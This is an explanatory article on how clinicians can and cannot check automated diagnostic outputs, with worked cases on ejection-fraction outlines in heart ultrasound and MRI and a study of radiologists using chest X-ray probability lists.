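# Clinician review of automated diagnostic outputs: when a doctor can check the machine's work and when not

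## What it means to check a diagnostic tool

Diagnostic software analyzes medical images, heart tracings and patient records and produces a finding. A clinician usually reviews the finding before anyone acts on it, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. In a brief on AI in clinical work, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's job as shifting from decision-maker to reviewer. It adds that the arrangement relies on people to review effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. How well the review protects the patient depends a good deal on what the software shows the clinician.

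Software can draw the edge of the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body, on an ultrasound video of the heart. It then uses that outline to calculate the ejection fraction, the percentage of the blood in the chamber that leaves with each beat. A cardiologist can see in ten seconds whether the line follows the chamber wall or cuts across it. If the line is off, the cardiologist can move it, which changes the percentage. He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) timed this work in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*. Cardiologists took a median of 54 seconds to settle on a final value from the software's outline. Sonographers, the technicians who record and measure heart ultrasounds, took a median of 119 seconds to draw an outline themselves.

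Suppose a ward screen shows that a patient has a 30% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor can do little to check that number in ten seconds. They can compare it with what they remember of the patient, or walk to the bedside, but the rest of the screen would look the same if the right figure were 10%. Waiting to see what happens doesn't settle it either, because a patient whose true risk is 30% will probably stay well.

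*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defines verification as determining whether a candidate answer is correct. It argues that an AI's explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it makes verification easier, and illustrates this with a maze. Finding a way through takes a long search, but once software has drawn a path, a person need only follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. The ventricle outline is much like the drawn path. The sepsis score is closer to being told only that a path exists, which leaves the person to trust the claim, ignore it or solve the maze.

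### Kinds of output

A measurement is a quantity taken from the patient's data, such as the ejection fraction. Software often draws a contour, the outline of an organ or lesion, and measures from that. A mark is a box, arrow or coloured patch that directs the reader to part of an image. A classification puts the case in a category, such as bleeding or no bleeding. A risk score gives the probability that the patient has a condition or will develop it. Drafted text is prose, usually a report, for the clinician to edit and sign.

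In its 2022 guidance *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes software that only directs attention to parts of an image from software that also gives the likelihood, type or severity of disease. In one of its examples, a program marks nodules (small round spots) on a lung CT scan and gives each a probability of malignancy. A radiologist can look at a marked spot and decide whether it is a nodule, but it is much harder to tell by looking whether a given probability, such as 40%, is right.

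Diagnostic tools often produce several kinds of output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for head CT scans whose outputs include a flag in the radiologist's queue, a probability of bleeding, a heat map or outline over the suspect region, and a pre-worded report. A radiologist who "checks the AI" on such a scan is doing several tasks, some much harder than others.

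### Where the reviewer stands

The clinician may read first and form a view before seeing the output. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* calls this the second-reader approach. In concurrent reading, the output is on the screen while the clinician reads. In a third arrangement, the tool may finish before the clinician starts, and the clinician then approves or corrects a completed measurement, a list of suspicious spots or a draft.

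In the remaining arrangement, the clinician sees only the cases that the tool flags. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a review of ways to combine software with radiologists, describes designs in which the software passes the lowest-risk examinations as normal without a radiologist reading them. Across the studies that tried this, the share passed unread ranged from 20% to 70%. A radiologist cannot catch a cancer in an examination they never see. Removing low-risk examinations also raises the proportion of cancers among those the radiologist does read, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a higher proportion may shift how readily radiologists call an image abnormal, without their noticing.

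Even when clinicians review every case, it matters whether they form their own judgment before or after seeing the machine's output. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people who have already seen a system's output tend to notice the information that agrees with it. Some hospitals and researchers therefore consider cognitive forcing, which requires clinicians to record their own judgment before they see the machine's. The drawback is that the clinician must do the whole task every time.

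### Four ways to check

The easiest check is to look at the evidence the tool displays, such as the contour on the ventricle or the box around the nodule. This works when that evidence settles the question, but much of the explanation that developers provide does not settle it. A heat map, for instance, only colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software. Fok and Weld acknowledge that highlighting can expose an error, as when a lung-cancer classifier highlights an artefact outside the lung. But they think such cases are rare, because software often errs for plausible reasons. Sometimes the software also highlights the wrong evidence for a correct diagnosis, which can lead a clinician to reject the diagnosis.

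A clinician can check a tool's output by reading the image or record independently and then comparing answers. This works for any output the clinician could have produced unaided, but it uses up the time the tool was meant to save.

Clinicians can check drafted text in a different way, by tracing a statement to its source. If a draft report contains the sentence "the nodule has grown since March", the radiologist can open the March scan and measure the nodule. Fok and Weld give a non-medical example, in which a reader can verify where Albert Einstein was born by reading a passage from a trusted source that names Ulm. However, tracing tests only the sentences in the draft, so it does not check for findings that the software left out.

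The clinician can also order an independent confirmatory test. People with diabetes can do this at home when an automated insulin pump proposes a dose that does not match how they feel. They can prick a finger and measure their blood glucose directly, which Gaube and colleagues list among the options for the pump's user. In a hospital, the confirmatory test may be a laboratory test or a biopsy, the removal of a tissue sample. A biopsy carries some risk, so nobody would order one for every output.

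The time and effort a clinician spends deciding whether an output is right also depends on how thorough the check is. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) express the trade-off as a formula in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. They assume that early checking catches the obvious errors, while deeper checking requires recomputation, cross-checking or an expert's opinion, so each further step takes more effort and finds less. They did not measure this, but it fits the ventricle well. A clinician can see at a glance that a line runs through the middle of the chamber, but needs much longer to find one that is two millimetres too far in.

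### Four questions for comparing tools

The same four questions apply to every tool. Can the reviewer see the evidence? Can this particular reviewer judge it? Does checking take less work than doing the task unaided? Does the check catch both misses (real findings the tool does not report) and false alarms (reported findings that are not there)?

Some experimental evidence supports putting visible evidence first. Fok and Weld tabulate 29 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice and an explanation. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five, and in those five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. In three others the pair also outperformed either alone, but did so even without the explanation. The other 21 showed no such gain. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, working from published results,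 and the five successes involved mazes and quiz-like questions. The experiment on sepsis treatment was among those that showed no gain.

Visible evidence helps a doctor check a tool's output only if the doctor can interpret it. Fok and Weld borrow a related condition from psychologists who study group problem-solving: a member who cannot solve a problem must still know enough to recognise a correct solution. For example, when a tool outlines a possible bleed on a brain scan, a specialist in brain imaging may be able to tell whether it is a harmless calcium deposit, while an emergency doctor may not.

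A variant of the maze shows how much effort checking can take. Suppose the maze has three exits and the task is to find the nearest. Software names one exit and draws the path to it. The path is easy to follow but doesn't show whether another exit is closer. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would benefit from the help only if the software drew the shortest path to all three exits. A doctor weighing three possible diagnoses is in a similar position when the software gives reasons for only one.

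Tools differ more on the question about misses than on the other questions. Fok and Weld call the maze check one-sided because a valid path proves that the maze can be solved, but an invalid path does not prove that it can't. Checking the marks that software puts on images is one-sided in the same way. A radiologist can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the marked spot, but has to search the rest of the lung to find a nodule the software missed.

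### Measuring errors, and overlooking them

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom a tool correctly flags. If 100 patients have a tumour and the tool flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the tool correctly clears. If it clears 900 of 1,000 healthy patients, its specificity is also 90%. Prevalence is the share of people examined who have the disease. On chest X-rays it ranges from 1% to 20%, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026).

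The prevalence of a disease changes the reviewer's task even when the tool stays the same. Suppose a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads chest X-rays from 1,000 patients. At a prevalence of 1%, ten patients are ill. The tool flags nine of them along with 99 healthy people, so only one flag in twelve is right. The reviewer mostly dismisses false alarms, and would have to re-read all 892 unflagged images to be sure of finding the one missed case. At 20%, the tool flags 180 ill patients and 80 healthy ones, so most flags are right, and 20 missed cases are among the 740 unflagged images.

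All such figures depend on a reference standard, the best available answer against which researchers score a tool. For a suspected tumour, this might be a biopsy result. The FDA also accepts follow-up examinations and expert clinicians' readings, and asks manufacturers to describe which they used. The choice of standard can make a tool look more accurate than it is. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026), a review of software for detecting inflammation around tooth roots, criticises studies whose standard is a reading of the same image that the software analysed. It cites a label with a sensitivity of only 0.27 when scored against tissue under a microscope, so software that agreed perfectly with that label would miss most of the disease.

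Clinicians do not always check a machine's output when they can. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion, or the absence of one, over other available evidence. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports an experiment in which participants overlooked prescribing errors when the software raised no alert, and also acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Correct alerts, however, greatly reduced prescribing errors. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical decision software, uses the term "AI omission trust" for cases where a clinician treats a missing alert or a low risk score as reassurance.

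Automation bias may be worst when outputs are hardest to check. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found it in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was complicated to verify, although it had usually been attributed to divided attention. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, repeats the link between difficult verification and undue trust. The evidence is limited, however. Few of the studies that Lyell and Coiera reviewed reported a statistically significant difference from a control condition, and in the prescribing experiment more complex tasks did not produce more automation bias errors. If the link holds, more errors get through when checking is difficult, both because they are harder to see and because clinicians look less carefully.

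### One patient's result and the tool's record

Checking a result concerns one patient, whereas validation means running the tool on many patients, comparing its outputs with a reference standard and counting the errors. The FDA recommends that makers of detection software measure its performance with no clinician involved. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* (2026) describes a validation on 602 heart ultrasound studies, in which software took 23 measurements and disagreed less with any one human reader than three human readers disagreed among themselves. That is a good reason to use the tool, but a cardiologist who sees an odd-looking contour on a blurred image still has to decide whether to accept it.

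Nobody can confirm a 30% risk in one patient, but a risk score can be validated across many. Among 1,000 patients with that score, about 300 should develop the condition, and if only 100 do, the score is too high. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a clinician corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which staff look across many cases for recurring errors or declining performance. One method of systemic oversight is a sampled audit, the independent re-reading of a random selection of cases. An audit can reveal that a tool misses one tumour in ten, though usually too late to help the patients already sent home.

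### Conditions for effective oversight

Laws such as the European Union's AI Act increasingly require human oversight, but requiring it doesn't settle what makes it effective. Sterz and colleagues, drawing on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, derive four conditions from the purpose of oversight, which is to reduce risk. The overseer needs causal power, the ability to change the output or its effects. A radiologist who can amend a report only after the surgeon has acted on it lacks this. The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means understanding the situation well enough to recognise a risk and know what to do about it. The third condition is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or hours of dull monitoring can destroy. Finally, the overseer must have fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk.

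Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together also make a person morally responsible. On this view, a doctor who signs off a wrong output with no means of knowing it is wrong is not morally responsible for the error, whatever a court might decide. Hospitals can influence all four conditions, sometimes in unexpected ways. Holding reviewers accountable may make them more attentive, but if every override requires a written justification, some will let a doubtful output stand.

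Epistemic access varies most with the kind of output. Gaube and colleagues split the monitoring it requires into three steps: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. With a bare sepsis score, the information isn't available, since the screen shows nothing to compare the score with. With an unmarked nodule, the information is available on the scan, but the radiologist may not notice it because nothing draws attention to it.

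## Ejection fraction on heart ultrasound: a measurement drawn on the image

Doctors use the ejection fraction to classify heart failure and choose treatments. Below about 35%, they consider implanting a defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm, so an error of a few points can change a patient's treatment. Some of the software's errors are large and obvious, such as an outline that misses the chamber. Others are small and systematic, where the outline roughly follows the chamber wall but is slightly off in the same direction every time. A cardiologist who looks at the outline will catch most of the obvious errors but few of the small, systematic ones.

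### From video to percentage

A heart ultrasound study usually contains 60 to 120 short videos, but only a few show the left ventricle from the angle needed to calculate ejection fraction. These are taken from the tip of the heart and show either all four chambers or just the two left ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology in Cardiovascular Imaging* illustrates one program in which the operator picks the view and the software finds the most suitable heartbeat. The software then draws the inner border of the ventricle twice, once when the chamber is fullest (end-diastole) and once when it is emptiest (end-systole).

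EchoNet-Dynamic, a program from Stanford, outlines the ventricle in every frame. *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Echocardiography for Systolic Function Assessment* explains that its developers had 10,030 videos in which people had traced the ventricle only where it was fullest and emptiest, and that they trained the software to outline it in the remaining frames. Plotted frame by frame, the ventricle's size rises and falls with each beat. The peaks are the end-diastolic volumes and the troughs are the end-systolic volumes.

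The outline is flat, so the software has to infer a volume from it. It cuts the outline crosswise into a stack of thin discs, often 20, and assumes that each disc is round. A disc of diameter d and thickness h has a volume of π/4 × d² × h, and the volumes of all the discs add up to the volume of the chamber. If a second view is available, at roughly a right angle to the first, the software multiplies the two widths instead of squaring one. Real ventricles are not stacks of cylinders, and *Artificial Intelligence in Echocardiography* names this assumption as one reason why ultrasound can disagree with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the usual reference. The last step is simple arithmetic:

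ejection fraction = (end-diastolic volume − end-systolic volume) / end-diastolic volume

A misplaced outline is easy to spot because blood looks dark on ultrasound and muscle looks brighter, so the reader can see where the line should run. A line that bulges through the valve into the chamber above, or stops well short of the tip, is obvious to anyone who reads these scans. Three-dimensional scans take more work. According to a German expert proposal, *How can common errors in left heart echocardiography be avoided?*, the reader has to check the surface in several cross-sections and then correct it with mouse clicks.

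### The blinded trial

Bryan He and colleagues tested EchoNet-Dynamic at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, which had supplied none of the software's training data. They took 3,769 studies from the summer of 2019 and dropped 274 because the sonographers could not trace the ventricle on them. They randomly assigned each of the remaining 3,495 to have its first outline drawn by EchoNet-Dynamic or by one of 25 sonographers. Ten cardiologists then reviewed the studies in their ordinary reporting software, without knowing who or what had drawn the outline, and changed it where they saw fit.

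| | Software drew first | Sonographer drew first |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1,740 | 1,755 |
| Cardiologist changed the value by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Cardiologist changed the value at all | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| Average change | 2.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Cardiologist's median time | 54 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Change moved the patient across the 35% line | 1.3% | 3.1% |

To keep the cardiologists blinded, He and colleagues had the software outline a single heartbeat, as a sonographer would, although it can measure many. When asked to guess the source of the outline, the cardiologists were right in 32% of studies, wrong in 24% and unsure in 43%. The blinding worked, so their distrust or admiration of AI can't explain much of the difference.

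The 16.8% is the share of studies in which the cardiologist, after seeing the software's outline, settled on an ejection fraction more than 5 points from the software's. It is not the software's error rate, because a study with a wrong outline still counts as a success if the cardiologist left the outline alone. The trial also didn't plant known errors among the outlines, so it did not measure how often cardiologists catch them.

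The same trial also compared the cardiologists' final values with older readings. Every study already had an ejection fraction from the patient's original clinical report, signed by a cardiologist in 2019. In the software group, the final values differed from those earlier ones by 6.3 points on average, and by more than 5 points in half of the studies. Readings of the same heart by two cardiologists on separate occasions were thus more than twice as far apart as the cardiologists' final values were from the software's outline, a gap of less than 3 points. He and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, the pull of a first estimate on the final one. Many of the cardiologists would presumably have settled on another number if they had started with a blank image.

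The earlier reports also offer some evidence in the software's favour. The final values differed from the 2019 readings by 6.3 points when cardiologists started from the software's outline and by 7.2 points when they started from a sonographer's. The cardiologists of 2019 never saw the software's outline, so anchoring on it can't have produced that advantage. But this comparison measures only agreement between readers. Determining which outline was closer to the truth would have required a better measurement of the same hearts, such as an MRI scan. The software also had no advantage in the 648 studies with poor images, where cardiologists changed both kinds of first estimate by about 4 points.

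The cardiologist's 54 seconds cover only one measurement, and automation tends to increase the number of measurements. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* summarises a randomized trial in Japan in which sonographers with AI assistance recorded 3.4 times as many quantities per examination in slightly less time. If the cardiologist checks each one as carefully as the ventricle outline, much of the work saved for the sonographer shifts to the cardiologist.

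### What a glance misses

A heart that holds 120 mL when full and 60 mL after it contracts has an ejection fraction of (120 − 60) / 120, or 50%. If the software draws the outline slightly too large on the contracted frame and gets 66 mL, an overestimate of 10%, the calculated ejection fraction becomes (120 − 66) / 120, or 45%.

A small shift in the line is enough to cause that. Volume depends on the square of the width, so an outline 5% too wide makes the volume about 10% too large. An emptied ventricle of 60 mL might be 7 cm long and 4 cm across, so a 5% error in width is 2 mm, or 1 mm on each side. The walls in the image are often blurred by more than that, so the outline would look to a cardiologist as if it followed the wall.

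The standard score for outlines, the Dice coefficient, would not reveal the problem either. It is twice the area two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so identical outlines score 1. *Artificial Intelligence and the Expanding Universe of Cardio-Oncology* gives a score of 0.92 for EchoNet-Dynamic. The outline in the example would score about 0.98 against the correct one, but the ejection fraction would still be off by 5 percentage points.

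The effect grows as the heart weakens, because 10% of the smaller volume is then more blood. A patient with volumes of 120 and 75 mL has an ejection fraction of 37.5%. Overestimating the 75 mL by the same 10% lowers the ejection fraction to 31%, below the usual threshold for considering a defibrillator.

An outline can also fit the heart wall exactly but be drawn on the wrong frame. If the software picks a frame a few frames before the heart has finished contracting, the measured volume is too large. *Echo-ODE*, which presents a method for keeping outlines consistent from frame to frame, warns that inconsistent ones can lead software to misjudge the phase of the heartbeat. To catch a wrongly chosen frame, the cardiologist has to play the video around it, not just look at the outline. Errors in the two volumes can also cancel out. If the software overestimates both by 10%, to 132 and 66 mL,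 the ejection fraction is still 50%.

Human readers disagree by at least 5 points, as the trial's comparison with the 2019 reports showed, so a cardiologist who gets 50% where the software has 45% has no strong reason to think the software is wrong. But different readers err in different directions, and much of that error averages out over many patients. A program that always outlines the ventricle too large in the emptiest frame lowers every patient's ejection fraction, even though each outline looks acceptable.

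*Single-Site Experience with an Automated Artificial Intelligence Application* reports that ejection fractions were 4.5 points lower from the software than from human tracings, because the software measured a larger volume for the emptied heart. The study attributes the gap to human error, arguing that the people tracing systematically drew that volume too small. That may be right, but the gap widened as image quality fell, which could reflect guesswork by either the person tracing or the software. Merin, Gvili Perelman and colleagues (2026), in *Association of echocardiographic findings with mortality*, found the opposite pattern with a fully automated program, whose ejection fractions were higher than the human ones overall.

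Commercial programs also disagree with each other. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* describes a 2026 comparison by Szasz and colleagues, who ran different platforms on the heart ultrasounds of 116 people. The platforms differed significantly on six of ten measurements, though by no more than human readers do. If a hospital changes supplier between a patient's two visits, it could therefore record a decline in a heart that has not changed. Detecting this kind of bias requires auditing a sample of measurements against a better reference, because checking single outlines does not reveal it.

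### Outlines on cardiac MRI

MRI shows the same division between gross and small errors, with better numbers. The scanner takes a stack of parallel slices through the heart, from the base, where the valves are, to the tip (apex). Someone has to outline the chambers on 10 to 15 slices, both when the heart is fullest and when it is emptiest. Even experienced physicians may need 20 to 30 minutes for this, according to *Clinical Performance and Role of Expert Supervision of Deep Learning* (Retson, Masutani and Golden, 2020). Automation therefore saves far more time on MRI than on ultrasound.

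For *Precision, prognosis, and clinical performance of rounded and trabecular segmentation* (2026), Joy, Moon and colleagues had specialists inspect the outlines drawn by the researchers' own program for 1,594 consecutive patients at a London hospital, including those with bad images. The specialists found errors that they judged to change a volume by more than 1 mL in 0.6% of images and fewer than 4% of patients. Most were "obvious and easy to correct", according to the paper. Several of the researchers own shares in the company commercialising the program.

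Hadler, Ammann and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of vendor artificial intelligence solutions for automated post-processing*, report a much higher figure. They compared two commercial programs, cvi42 and Medis Suite, and a Siemens research application with outlines that an expert had drawn by hand for 346 patients, and found that just under three slices per patient needed correction on average. They also counted the right ventricle, and their threshold for overlap was strict, set so that about a quarter of one expert's outlines would fail when compared with another's. The programs and patients also differed from Joy's. Still, part of the gap probably comes from the method. Joy's specialists judged whether a finished line was wrong, while Hadler's expert drew a line without seeing the software's, so the comparison included differences that Joy's specialists might have let pass.

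Specialists can disagree even about visible errors. Two of Joy's specialists separately checked the simpler of two kinds of outline on 533 scans. At least one saw an error for 15 patients, but both saw it for only 10.

None of these studies timed the corrections. If a full set of outlines takes 20 to 30 minutes, one slice takes about two minutes, so redrawing three should take about six, plus the time to look through the rest. By this rough estimate, most of the time saving remains.

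The errors cluster at the base and apex, so the reviewer knows where to look. Joy and colleagues found 66% of them at the base, 26% at the apex and 8% in between. Retson and colleagues found 73% at the base with an older program that left visible errors in five out of six cases. A slice at the base may contain ventricle, valve and the chamber above, all blurred together. Experts use lengthwise images to decide whether to include the slice in the measurement, but they still disagree.

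Of Hadler's three programs, the Siemens application left out the expert's top slice at the base of the left ventricle about 40% of the time. The other two rarely did, but they added a slice above it in 11% to 13% of cases. As a result, the Siemens application underestimated the volume of the full ventricle by 8 mL on average, while the others came within 2 mL. Its ejection fractions were only 2 points too high, because it also underestimated the emptied ventricle and the errors largely cancelled. At the apex, all three programs missed more than a fifth of the slices, but this had little effect because the chamber is tiny there.

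Clinicians can also look for errors in unusual hearts. A fifth of the errors in Joy's patients came from extreme anatomy, such as a large bulge in the wall, or from badly corrupted images. Hadler and colleagues had to exclude four patients because a program failed outright. One had a large blood clot inside the chamber, and another had very large papillary muscles, which project into the ventricle and anchor its valve. In the other two, a program skipped good slices in the middle of the heart. A reviewer would notice a missing outline. But in the 31 patients with enlarged, weakened hearts, the programs did draw outlines, and the resulting volumes were scattered more widely around the expert's than is usual between human readers.

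Some of the largest systematic differences on MRI come from differing conventions rather than errors. The line can run smoothly around the inside of the chamber, counting the papillary muscles as blood, or it can trace around every strand of muscle. Joy and colleagues applied both methods to 4,118 healthy people, and the detailed line gave an ejection fraction about 4 points higher. Among 1,215 patients, the choice of method moved 4% across the 35% threshold and 6% across the 50% threshold. Both lines look right because each is correct by its own convention, so the reviewer needs to know which convention the program follows and which one the treatment guideline calls for, though many guidelines don't specify one.

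The software was still more consistent than a person. Joy and colleagues had 109 people scanned twice, nearly all within a week. An ejection fraction had to change by about 7 points to stand out from measurement noise when the program's uncorrected outlines were used, and by more than 9 when a clinician with 20 years' experience measured it. A program that repeats the same mistake would also do well on this test. But when a hospital monitors a patient's heart through months of chemotherapy, consistency may matter more than accuracy, provided the hospital keeps using the same program.

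### The same number without an outline

A neural network can estimate ejection fraction directly from the video, without outlining the chamber. PanEcho, trained on about a million videos from Yale, estimates dozens of quantities this way, and EchoNet has a direct estimator alongside the part that traces the outline. Other software predicts a low ejection fraction from an electrocardiogram, which contains no picture of the chamber. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* points out that without an outline to check, clinicians cannot verify such a result by eye. Their remaining option is to read the video independently.

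The loss is clearest when the software fails badly. Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, ran PanEcho and EchoNet's direct estimator on 1,353 studies from a Boston hospital. Both were off by more than 6 points on average, and both tended to rate weak hearts as stronger than they were. EchoNet did much worse on videos made with a contrast agent, which sonographers can inject to brighten the blood when the heart walls are hard to see, as they often are in obese patients. Its training videos included no such images, and its estimates for them fell between 50% and 70% almost regardless of the patient, with an average error of 15 points.

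An ejection fraction of 60% looks normal on a screen even when it is wrong. An outlining program that had not been trained on contrast images might well have drawn a line in the wrong place, and the cardiologist would have seen it, although Kabra and colleagues did not test this. They instead used a second program to predict which videos EchoNet would misread and withhold those estimates. Withholding estimates for half of the studies reduced EchoNet's average error from 6.1 to 5.2 points, a modest improvement for so many cases left without an estimate.

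A heat map doesn't let a doctor check the ejection fraction the way an outline does. Mayo Clinic's *How artificial intelligence (AI) helps determine ejection fraction from a single frame* (2026) describes a model that estimates the ejection fraction from one still image, which no cardiologist could do by measuring. The heat maps mostly peak over the left ventricle, which is reassuring about where the model gets its information, but the map would look much the same whether the estimate was 45% or 50%.

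Yamaguchi, Kosaka and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted interpretation of systolic function by echocardiogram*, asked five cardiologists with basic ultrasound training to estimate the ejection fraction of 48 heart failure patients by eye. A month later, the five repeated the task with an AI estimate on the screen but no outline. The spread among them fell from 6.1 points to 2.5, below the 3.1 among five experts. Their error, measured against the experts' average, fell less, from 7.5 points to 5.6. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, since they were seeing the patients for the second time. Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring may have played a part. The figures fit that explanation, because the five doctors moved closer to one another and to AI estimates that differed from the experts' by 5.8 points on average.

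## Chest X-rays: when checking means reading the image again

Some chest X-ray software gives the radiologist only a list of findings with a probability for each, such as pneumonia 0.7 and enlarged heart 0.2. The list doesn't show where on the film the signs of pneumonia are, so to judge whether 0.7 is reasonable, the radiologist has to search both lungs for white patches, decide whether any looks like pneumonia, and estimate how likely that is. This is the same work as making the diagnosis, whereas a cardiologist checking a ventricle outline on the screen doesn't have to draw it.

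Radiologists search most of the film. *Seeing through experts' eyes* tracked the gaze of five radiologists on each of 41 chest X-rays. They looked longest at the lungs and heart, less at the edges, and followed similar patterns. A low probability of pneumonia saves no effort either, because confirming that a film shows none requires looking everywhere it might be.

When software draws a box around a suspicious spot, false alarms are easy to dismiss, but a radiologist still has to search the whole film for anything the software missed. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) showed three radiologists 180 films with such boxes. Of these films, 120 had a lung nodule or mass, and the boxes were set to a sensitivity of 80%, which leaves about 24 of the 120 unmarked. If the software gives only a list of probabilities, the radiologist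 has to do a full search for every finding.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether such a list helps. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read the X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with an algorithm's list of probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and some with both the list and the history.

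The algorithm, CheXpert, dates from 2019. Its developers trained it on 224,316 chest X-rays, and it analyses only the image. The experiment is also several years old. An earlier draft of the paper, with the same title (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), already reported results from 180 radiologists. A current algorithm would probably be more accurate, but if it presented its probabilities in the same way, they would be no easier to check.

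Agarwal and colleagues wanted to compare how the same radiologist judged the same film with and without the list. Because radiologists may remember a film they have already seen, the team ran three versions of the experiment. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read 60 films once. In another, 33 staff radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 films under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The other 35 read 50 films without the list and then read them again with it. The results were similar in all three versions.

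Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York set the reference standard. A finding counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the specialists, who could have been wrong. Many chest findings have no better reference standard. Apart from imaging, for example, only surgery or an autopsy can establish that a heart is enlarged. A radiologist who doubts the software's figure for such a finding often has no confirmatory test to order.

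By this standard, the algorithm was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking films from least to most likely to show a finding. Most of them would have come closer to the specialists by copying its probabilities. When the radiologists could see those probabilities, their own moved about 18% closer to the algorithm's, but on average their accuracy did not improve.

The radiologists were not faster with the list either. Reading a film took 2.8 minutes on average, and the list added about 4%, or some seven seconds. This is roughly what we would expect if they read the film as usual and then read the list. But the result is limited because they had to enter their own probabilities for the main groups of findings, regardless of what they thought of the algorithm. If a hospital let them accept the whole list with one click, they might save a lot of time, but mostly by not searching the film.

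The clinical history did help, bringing the radiologists' probabilities about 4% closer to the reference standard. A white patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood, and the X-ray alone may not show which. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. The algorithm had no access to the history, so the radiologist could use it to add information that a second look at the image could not provide.

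The average also hides gains and losses that cancelled out. The list helped when the algorithm gave a finding a very low probability, and did harm when the probability was intermediate. It also did harm when the radiologist, reading alone, would have been confident that the finding was absent. Overall, 48% of the radiologists did better with the list.

### Who gained from the list

*A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the public release of the experiment's data as Collab-CXR. The dataset covers 104 possible findings and records each radiologist's probability estimates, mouse clicks and seconds spent on each film. Other researchers have since used it to study which radiologists benefit from AI assistance.

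Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, compared radiologists with specialists on 15 findings, counting them as agreeing when the radiologist's probability fell on the same side of 50% as the specialists' average. They agreed 90.09% of the time without the list and 90.61% with it, or about one more correct judgment in 200. Agarwal and colleagues reported only 73% accuracy, but they counted decisions to treat or follow up, for just two broad groups of findings.

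Martin found that less accurate radiologists gained more from the list. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy also gained more. This is plausible, because a radiologist who knows which of their readings are unreliable knows when to consider the algorithm's. But the differences were small. Radiologists one standard deviation less accurate than average gained about 0.7 percentage points more, and those whose confidence matched their accuracy one standard deviation better than average gained about 0.5 points more. In a subsample of 140 radiologists, neither association was statistically significant.

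### How the radiologists weighed the algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how much weight the radiologists gave the algorithm. They used a standard formula from research on how people revise their beliefs, which works with odds, so that a probability of 20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25. It can be written as:

new odds = (strength of the algorithm's evidence)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

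The strength of the evidence is how many times more often the algorithm gives a given number for films with the disease than for films without it. If the strength counted only what the algorithm added to the radiologist's own reading, a radiologist who used both sources perfectly would have b = 1 and d = 1. The best fit to the data was b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the algorithm's evidence far less weight than their own.

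Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, and the algorithm's number is four times as common in films with pneumonia as in films without it. If the two assessments are independent, the odds should rise from 0.25 to 1, a probability of 50%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate rises to about 30%.

Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. Distrust probably doesn't explain much of it. The radiologists studied 50 example films with the algorithm's output before they began, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought the algorithm was inaccurate. Giving the algorithm too little weight would not by itself have made anyone's reading worse, because the radiologist would still have moved part of the way in the right direction.

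The harm came instead from the radiologists mistakenly treating the algorithm's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Say a faint shadow makes a radiologist think pneumonia is possible, and the algorithm gives a probability of 0.4 because of the same shadow. If the radiologist takes the 0.4 as fresh evidence and raises their estimate, they have counted the shadow twice. When the algorithm's probability was between 0.2 and 0.6, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although using both sources correctly would have lowered them.

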